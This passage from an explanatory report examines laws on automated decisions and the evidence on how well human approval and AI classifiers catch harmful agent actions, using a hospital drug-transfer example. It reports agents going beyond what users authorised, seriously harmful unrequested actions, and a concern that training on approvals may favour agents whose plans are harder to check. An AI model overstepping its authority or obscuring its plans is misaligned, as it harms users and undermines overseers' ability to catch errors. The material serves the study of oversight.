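A supplier therefore can't take a planner outside Article 22 just by calling its output a recommendation. The case involved two separate companies, so applying it to a planner and a pharmacist in the same hospital would extend the ruling. But if the pharmacist accepts almost all of the planner's rankings of patients, a court could well follow the same reasoning and treat the ranking as the decision.

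A decision can still count as solely automated if a person is involved in name only. In the UK, which kept the GDPR after Brexit and has since amended it, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that many employers thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions when the tools were in practice deciding alone. In one example the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement, a recruiter reviews every candidate's scores and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides whom to progress or reject. Reviewing only the high scorers would not be enough, because the software would have rejected everyone else by itself.

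The same Act requires less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their process counts as entirely automated only if it gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. If a clerk could open each file but never did, the process would not count as entirely automated under this test, but it probably would under the one that applies to hospitals.

Breaches can be expensive. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) describes a fine of nearly €500,000 for a financial company whose algorithms rejected credit-card applications from people with good credit, without human oversight. The company was fined because it did not adequately answer customers who asked for reasons, so the case illustrates the risk of failing to explain automated decisions more than the risk of automating them.

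In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have listed the cases in which organisations may automate a decision and made clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In February 2026, national governments discussed their own draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). No amendment to the article seems to have become law by December 2026, so the original wording still applies, but anyone granting a mandate under it should check the current text.

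### Statutes that require human judgement

Some statutes explicitly reserve a decision for a person. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent, licensed health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. In older statutes the requirement is easier to miss, because it may consist of a phrase such as "if the officer is satisfied that".

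Many people expect the EU's AI Act to contain a general requirement of this kind, but it doesn't. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services and those that prioritise patients in emergency care. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

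- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

None of this requires anyone to approve each output. Supervision by exception could satisfy Article 14 if the overseer has the time and information to step in. Full delegation is harder to reconcile with Article 14, because people who can't stop or reverse an individual plan can override little of what the system does. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

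The same article does explicitly require human approval in some cases. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There is an exception for policing and border control where the double check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators extended the deadlines. They separated the AI Act amendments from the rest of the Digital Omnibus so that they could do this in time, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and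 on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, also links oversight to risk. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) calls for formal, fail-safe oversight where automated decisions are likely to put people's rights at high risk, but accepts that lower-risk uses may justify a lighter approach.

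German administrative law limits automation according to the kind of thinking a decision needs. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue an administrative act (a formal ruling in an individual case) entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, such as how long to give an owner to repair an unsafe wall. A margin of judgement is room to decide whether a vague legal term, such as "suitable", fits the facts. A computer alone could therefore set a fee from a statutory table, if a law allowed it, but could not set the owner's deadline, however little was at stake.

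This test would severely restrict AI planners, which are useful mainly because they can choose between courses of action that nobody wrote down in advance. An authority might try to remove the choice by adopting internal guidelines that settle every case, but German lawyers disagree about whether that is enough, because the statute still gives the authority discretion that it is supposed to exercise.

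Canada's federal government instead bases the requirement for a human decision on the decision's likely consequences. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four impact levels. Level I decisions often have brief, reversible effects, while the effects of level IV decisions are often irreversible and perpetual. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The department's deputy head must also approve a level III system before it starts work, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must do so for a level IV system.

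The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its November 2024 draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, still required a person to make the final decision at the upper levels. The draft also proposed that people at the lower levels take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system.

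Departments determine a system's level with a questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A system is at level III if it scores more than half of the risk points, but a department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points may deduct 15% from the risk score. For example, a hypothetical system that scores 96 for risk, or 57%, belongs at level III, where a person must make the decision. If its safeguards earn the deduction, its score falls to about 82, or 48%, which puts it at level II, where no person has to decide. The rule is sensible if the safeguards work as well as a person would, but the questionnaire records only that they exist. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which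 can also lower the level.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a system that analyses data to sort and triage work. The system scored 30 for risk, was rated level I and may make decisions without direct human involvement.

The German and Canadian tests can give opposite results. A minor decision that calls for some judgement may be fully automated in Canada but not in Germany. The Canadian test is the better model for an organisation that is free to write its own rules, because it requires human involvement where mistakes do lasting damage. But the German test has an advantage in court because a judge can apply it by reading the statute, without relying on the authority's own estimate of the risk.

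### The power to delegate

Statutes often give a power to a particular office-holder, and under an old common-law principle, someone who holds a delegated power may not pass it on without authority. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that officials could exercise ministers' powers on their behalf. An official had signed a wartime order requisitioning a company's food factory, and the company objected that the Commissioners had never considered the matter themselves. The court upheld the order. Lord Greene said that ministers have too many functions to attend to all of them personally, so in law the official's decision was the minister's own, and the minister would answer for it to Parliament.

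Lord Greene started from the fact that attention is scarce, which is also the best argument for delegating to an AI planner. But he had in mind responsible officials. A minister chooses them for their seniority and experience, and Parliament can blame the minister for choosing badly. Software holds no office, so his conclusion does not clearly extend to it, even though a minister can answer to Parliament for a computer system as well as for a civil servant. The principle has limits even for people. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the law required the Secretary of State to consider his detention personally and a junior minister had done it instead.

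Legislators can remove the doubt, and some did so long before today's AI. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, if one of the Secretary of State's officers is responsible for its operation. Australia's social security legislation treats the output of an approved computer program as the decision of the department's head.

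Without such a provision, an automated decision may not legally count as a decision. The Full Court of Australia's Federal Court reached that result in 2018 in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. A tax officer had entered details into a system that produced a letter from a template. The letter appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 from Mr Pintarich in settlement of his tax debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office then told him that he still owed interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office, holding that a decision generally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had never concluded that the office should waive the interest, so the letter didn't express a decision to waive it.

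Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, because automated systems increasingly do the thinking that officials used to do. He was concerned that if a decision requires a mental process, a public body can send out a clear, official-looking decision and later disown it, leaving the person who relied on it to bear the loss.

Pintarich was decided on a mismatch between what an officer intended and what a computer printed, and it does not ban automated decisions. A court might decide differently if an agency had deliberately put a planner in charge and meant to be bound by its output. Still, the majority's test is awkward for full delegation, where by design no official forms a view about the individual case. A public body that relies on a planner in this way risks having its decisions set aside, possibly thousands at once. It should find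 the provision that grants the power, check who may exercise it, and get express authority for automation if that person is a named official.

Private companies have more freedom. A board can usually let software place orders, subject to the company's constitution and its contracts. But a principal cannot grant a power it lacks. If the two hospitals in the drug transfer are separate legal bodies, the group's head office may have no right to move the sister hospital's stock, in which case a planner acting for head office would have no right to move it either.

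### Safeguards where automation is allowed

The UK has gone furthest towards allowing automated decisions by default and relying on safeguards to protect people. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added Articles 22A to 22D to the UK GDPR, and they have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation no longer has to fit every significant automated decision into one of the old exceptions. Instead, it must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and give them access to human intervention.

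Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, including health data. A significant decision that uses such data can be solely automated in only two cases. The first is when the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data involved. The second is when there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Police forces may skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

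Much of the detail is still undecided. Ministers can make regulations that define which kinds of human involvement are meaningful and add to the safeguards. The regulator, the ICO, had also not finished its guidance in May 2026, when it issued a draft assessment of the guidance's likely costs (ICO, 2026).

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act has a similar design but isn't in force yet. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader AI law that had never taken effect (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general has finished the necessary rules by then. A pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the Act further (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

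The Colorado law applies when software that processes personal data materially influences a decision about someone's access to, or terms for, services such as housing, insurance, employment or health care. The organisation must give notice beforehand. If the outcome is bad for the person, the organisation must explain the decision within 30 days. The person can also ask for a meaningful human review, which the organisation must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training and the authority to override the result. People have no right to refuse automation in advance. DLA Piper (2026) contrasts this with California's privacy regulations, which include an opt-out but let businesses avoid it by offering an appeal to a human reviewer.

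Review after the event works well for a rejected loan, because the lender can still pay out the money the next week. It helps a patient much less if their drug has already gone to another hospital. People also cannot contest a decision they never heard about, and the next patient at the sister hospital would have no reason to suspect that a planner had sent away its stock of the drug the day before. The British and Colorado laws therefore offer the least protection when a mistake is fast, hidden and permanent. An organisation that wants a person involved in such cases has to require it in its own mandate.

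### The gloves and the vials

The law does not reserve the glove order for a person. The order decides nothing about an individual, no statute requires a person to choose the delivery day for 40 boxes, and a hospital that may buy gloves may normally let its software order them under an existing contract. Canada's rules would not apply even if a federal department used the same planner to place the order. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes repetitive clerical tasks, cost calculations from published prices, and anything else that does not affect the rights, privileges or interests of individuals.

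The transfer of ten vials is a harder case, and the answer depends on the information the planner uses. In the original example, the planner used only stock counts and average consumption. A more sophisticated planner might read patients' records and send the drug to the hospital whose patients need it most. The table applies each law to both versions.

| Law | Vials moved on stock counts alone | Vials moved on patients' records |
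|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably outside | Barred without a person if it seriously affects an identifiable patient, unless an exception for health data applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Probably outside | Much the same bar, with the four safeguards if an exception applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Probably outside | Oversight but not approval, if the planner counts as high-risk, for example because it prioritises emergency patients |
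| Canada's directive (federal departments only) | Probably outside | A person decides if the system scores at level III or IV |
| Germany, section 35a | Outside, as a stock movement is not an administrative act | Usually outside, unless it takes the form of a ruling on someone's entitlement |
| Colorado's Act (from January 2027) | Outside, as the planner uses no personal data | Notice, explanation and human review if it reduces a patient's access to care |

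The middle column contains "probably" because small numbers can identify people. If only one patient at the sister hospital takes the drug, a weekly usage figure of one vial may be information about that patient, so data protection law could apply after all.

These laws have a perverse effect on the drug transfer. A planner that uses data about patients' needs triggers several of them, while one without any patient data triggers hardly any, although it is more likely to leave someone without treatment. This is because legislators wrote most of these rules for decisions such as loans, benefits and jobs, where an organisation judges a named applicant. A stock transfer can do as much harm without judging anyone. If a hospital group withheld patient data from its planner merely to avoid Article 22, it would reduce its legal risk but increase the risk to its patients.

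Other laws may require a person in the process. If the hospitals are separate legal bodies in the EU, the transfer may count as wholesale distribution of medicines, which requires a licence and a qualified person responsible for the operation. That person doesn't have to approve every shipment, but could hardly do the job properly without a say in the planner's rules. Prescribing the drug to a patient is a separate decision that the planner's mandate doesn't cover.

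So in most of these places, the group could probably let its planner move the vials based only on stock counts without breaking the laws on automated decisions, as long as the group has the right to move them. But being legal would not make it wise to give the planner that authority. Canada's test doesn't bind hospitals, but it offers a reasonable way to decide which transfers should need a person's approval. A transfer that could leave a patient without a drug that nobody can replace in time has effects that are hard or impossible to reverse. Under that test, a pharmacist would make the final decision, whether or not the planner had access to patients' names.

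## How well human approval catches bad plans

A pharmacist who has to approve every transfer of a scarce drug protects patients only if she stops the transfers that would harm them. An organisation should find out how well a human check works before deciding whether to keep it. It needs to measure both the catch rate, which is the share of harmful plans the reviewer stops, and the false-block rate, which is the share of sound plans she stops by mistake. Both are needed because a pharmacist who rejected every transfer would have a perfect catch rate but would also block the transfers the hospital needs.

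Researchers can't get either figure from ordinary records, because people seldom recheck a plan once a reviewer has approved it. Instead, researchers show reviewers errors that the researchers already know about and count how many the reviewers catch.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, can run commands and change files on the user's computer. By default, it used to need the user's permission before doing either. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for many subscribers to "auto mode", in which a second AI model, called a classifier, blocks actions it flags as dangerous and allows the rest.

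Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the evidence for the change, including an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Anthropic hired them through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

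The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
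| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Removing the human approver would lose the organisation all 143 of her catches if nothing replaced her, but only the 6 that she alone made if the classifier stayed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, rather than 6. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which would make human approval a weaker backup. However, Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and a few unusual ones could have produced much of this pattern.

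The testers also did worse as their sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

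### What people do in real use

Anthropic's usage records suggest that many customers had stopped relying on approval prompts to check Claude Code's actions. Users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

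The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Claude presents plans less often than it asks to run commands, and a plan gives the reader something to disagree with. The rejection rate fits the earlier point that people can notice errors in a whole plan that they would miss in a single action. It doesn't show that people are good at catching dangerous plans, though, because a programmer may reject a safe plan for being clumsy or for solving the wrong problem.

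Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level at which an agent might delete rows from a live company database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

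### How far to trust these figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial reason to make the decision that the comparison supports. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic commissioned the study and published the results itself. The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear whether the figure applies to people other than the testers.

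The testers had no stake in the code. Someone who is about to lose a month of her own work probably reads a deletion command more carefully than someone paid to try out a product. Approving a destructive command may also be reasonable in a test environment, where there is nothing valuable to destroy. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew that someone was watching, so a real reviewer who faces subtle errors unobserved could do worse. Because these differences could skew the result either way, 13.6% is a poor estimate for a hospital pharmacist, but it is good evidence that requiring someone to click "approve" can, by itself, provide very little protection.

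A 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of careless review. If 99% of requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. An organisation whose reviewers approve nearly everything can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the reviewers are careless or the AI's plans are good.

The comparison of flagged sessions has a different weakness because users chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have had less experience than those who switched, or worked on different projects. Also, if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the percentage of serious ones would fall even if their number stayed the same. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't resolve either problem.

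Anthropic reports no false-block rate for the testers or the classifier in the experiment. This is a serious gap, because a classifier could reach 89% by blocking half of everything. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly fills the gap, though with different data and possibly a different version of the classifier. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the complete system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be half that or nearly twice that.

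Some of those 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action, so people with a stake in the work do sometimes catch bad ones. Anthropic says the 17% is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Both posts advise against relying on auto mode alone for high-stakes infrastructure.

### Catch rates in other experiments

Independent experiments have found higher human catch rates, though their conditions were easier in some ways and harder in others. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve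 every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and 5.9% of the required ones.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each work on six tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The programmers found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%.

| Experiment | Bad cases | How common they were | Catch rate |
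|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | Actions the user had not asked for | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed its checks but was wrong | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |

One likely reason for the spread is how often something was wrong. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were bad. At the hypothetical hospital group, 1% of plans are bad (an invented figure), so a reviewer would have far less reason to expect a bad one. Yan's sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue.

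How often people catch errors also depends on the kind of error. Yan's participants stopped most attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% of them let the assistant phone the airport, which was also outside the task. They may not have minded the call. In the programming study, the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An average catch rate can therefore hide a type of error that reviewers almost never notice.

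### What the reviewer can see

Reviewers can only judge what they are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and attributes 105 of them partly to a failure of user review. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave too little information to judge because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

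The hypothetical drug transfer has the same problem, since its four fields look ordinary. A screen that also showed "leaves 2 vials at this hospital; no resupply this week" would give the pharmacist a reason to stop.

People tend to accept what an automated system proposes, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people who had only the instruments. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Both effects apply whenever a clerk reviews a planner's finished plan.

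People also tend not to notice when they miss defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the silent defects they failed to fix. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. So an organisation learns somewhat more from how long its approvers spend than from asking them whether they are checking properly, which reveals little. Time is still an imperfect measure, because a reviewer who finds a defect also needs time to fix it.

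### Whether scrutiny fades with experience

The tester study measured people over a single session, but reviewers in a hospital or a bank approve plans for months. The best evidence over that length of time comes from open-source software, where an AI agent proposes a change to a program and a person reviews it before it takes effect. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such changes in the first seven months of 2025, for 11,429 reviews in total. They compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second.

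Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. The rates are low because many reviews only comment, without approving or rejecting. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, although the proposed changes did not get smaller. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

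Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agent would have kept reading as closely, but those whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That inference is shaky because approvals usually need fewer comments than requests for changes. If the agents' code improved during 2025, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were just as careful. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

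A later analysis of the same data slightly weakens the case for habit. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no consistent decline with experience in the remaining comments' vocabulary, information content, technical detail or usefulness for making a change. Reviewers seem to have written fewer comments, but of about the same quality. A manager who reads a sample of a reviewer's comments may therefore see nothing wrong even if the reviewer's approval rate is climbing.

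Time stamps can also mislead. In the original study, the typical delay between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect this was because proposals waited longer in a queue, not because people spent longer reading them. An organisation that uses reviewing time as a warning sign therefore has to record how long each plan was open on the reviewer's screen.

### When review helps

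In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Practice may account for some of the gain, since there was no comparison group that didn't see its results. Still, if an hour or two of work with feedback can nearly double the catch rate, a poor result may reflect the conditions of review more than a fixed limit on human ability.

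People with more programming expertise also fixed more of the defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A hospital would therefore do better to have scarce-drug transfers reviewed by someone who knows the drugs than by someone who knows the planner.

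A recent failure made people more alert, but the effect may not last. The programmers caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had visibly failed. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the pattern is real, a visible failure does little to help people catch bad plans later the same day.

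People can also improve an agent's work by guiding it as well as approving it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which people who could steer an agent along the way got better results than the agent did alone. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. The studies of steering measured how well agents completed tasks, not how many dangerous actions people stopped, but they suggest that a person contributes more by helping to plan than by approving finished steps one by one.

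Asking people to review fewer actions may not be enough to help them catch bad ones. In one of Yan's groups, an AI model let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 excessive ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than people who reviewed every action. Another group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions sent to them, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. Yan cautions that this comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which actions each person saw. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel that it already protects them. A hospital that refers only its doubtful plans to a pharmacist should at least make clear that nobody has vetted them yet.

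### The overseer wears down

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem in industrial plants and is now a standard reference for work on oversight. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to supervise and to take over when something goes wrong. That person gets less practice at the work and loses track of the state of the plant, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Better automation makes this worse, because failures become rarer and the person gets even less practice.

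Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. (Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the case against fully autonomous agents.) They argue that an agent produces more plans, explanations and intermediate results than its user can follow while also doing her own work. She falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As she does less of the underlying work, they say, she loses the knowledge she would need to notice a mistake.

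Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that Bainbridge had no reason to consider. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident, simplified plans, which are even harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk of current methods and don't claim to have measured it in a deployed product.

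The evidence for the steps varies in strength. Almost every experiment described above fits the claim that people lapse into shortcuts. Some evidence from medicine supports the claim that they lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI assistance. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors detected a precancerous growth fell from about 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite self-reports and an early brain-recording study of people who wrote essays with AI. These are much weaker evidence for a claim about supervising agents at work.

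Mitchell and colleagues question the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent asks them to authorise actions and keep track of a running plan, not just judge documents. They agree in part that better explanations and logs could help, but say that explanations can be wrong and that tired people don't read them closely. They also reject the idea that better-behaved AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, partly because developers train it on the approvals of the same overworked people.

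Anthropic makes much the same observation as Mitchell and colleagues, that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic responded by replacing most of the approvals with software, while Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to repair the human check. The positions partly overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also recommend specifying which actions an agent may take without approval, so that people can save their attention for the rest. An organisation can measure, for each type of plan, whether a repaired check catches enough bad plans to justify the effort it takes.

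### Ways to repair the check

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies for developers and employers. They think several should work together, and some suit the hypothetical hospital group well.

In batch review, the reviewer sees a complete unit of work, such as a day's proposed transfers, instead of one request at a time. A pharmacist can then notice that four transfers take stock from the same small hospital, which she might miss if they arrived an hour apart. Pre-commitment counters anchoring by having her record her own decision before she sees the planner's proposal. This takes too long for a transfer of gloves but may be worthwhile for ten vials of a drug. A prompt such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" serves a similar purpose and takes less time, but it stops helping once people start pasting in the same answer.

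Other remedies change the reviewer's job. Employers can limit the length of reviewing sessions, rotate staff, and have pharmacists regularly plan some transfers without the planner so that they keep the skill. They can also make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving plans, since better screen design won't make a pharmacist careful if her bonus depends on how many plans she clears in a day.

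Mitchell and colleagues draw most of these ideas from research on other kinds of automation, and few have been tested with AI agents. They also mention early evidence that people dislike tools that make them think harder. So an organisation that adopts batch review should measure the share of bad plans its reviewers catch before and after the change.

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that such policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He proposed requiring government agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

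### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Airports have collected this kind of evidence for years. Their X-ray machines occasionally insert an image of a knife or bomb into the picture of a real bag, and the software records whether the screener reports it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same method for AI agents and call the planted errors canaries. The following example, again with invented figures, shows how a hospital group could run such a test on its scarce-drug transfers.

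1. Collect the errors. Staff write up 60 bad transfers based on past mistakes and near misses, including subtle ones. Two pharmacists who won't take part in the test judge each one separately, and the group uses only those that both would stop. This matters because experts often disagree: in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
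2. Make the test safe. Software cancels every planted transfer after the reviewer's decision, so approving one can't send a van. Managers tell the reviewers that tests will happen, but not when.
3. Plant the errors at random times, in the usual format and at a low rate. The group adds 10 a month to its 200 real scarce-drug transfers. More would produce results sooner, but would also teach reviewers to expect trouble and so inflate the catch rate.
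4. Count false blocks too. A second pharmacist re-examines the real transfers that reviewers stopped, without knowing who stopped them or why, and decides which were sound.
5. Run the same planted errors through any automatic check that would remain after delegation, and fill in a table like the one for Anthropic's testers.
6. Give reviewers their results at the end of each month, with the cases they missed.

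Suppose that after three months the reviewers have stopped 18 of 30 planted transfers. Their catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 42% to 75%. Narrowing the margin of error to ten percentage points either way takes nearly 100 planted errors. The plans with the most at stake are usually the rarest, so they take the longest to test. The group should not average in the glove orders, where errors are plentiful and mostly harmless.

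The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. If reviewers stopped 6 real errors in those three months and catch 60% of them, there were about 10 in all, and about 4 bad transfers reached a van. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the number that got through could be anywhere from 2 to 8. Anyone deciding whether review is worthwhile needs this figure, and no other hospital record would contain it.

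Suppose the automatic check stopped 24 of the 30 planted transfers and the pharmacists caught 4 of the 6 it missed. Without the pharmacists, 4 more of every 30 bad transfers would go through, a far greater loss than the 6 in 1,053 among Anthropic's testers. Two hospitals whose pharmacists have the same 60% catch rate could reasonably reach opposite decisions about removing them if one group catches transfers the software misses and the other catches only those it already stops.

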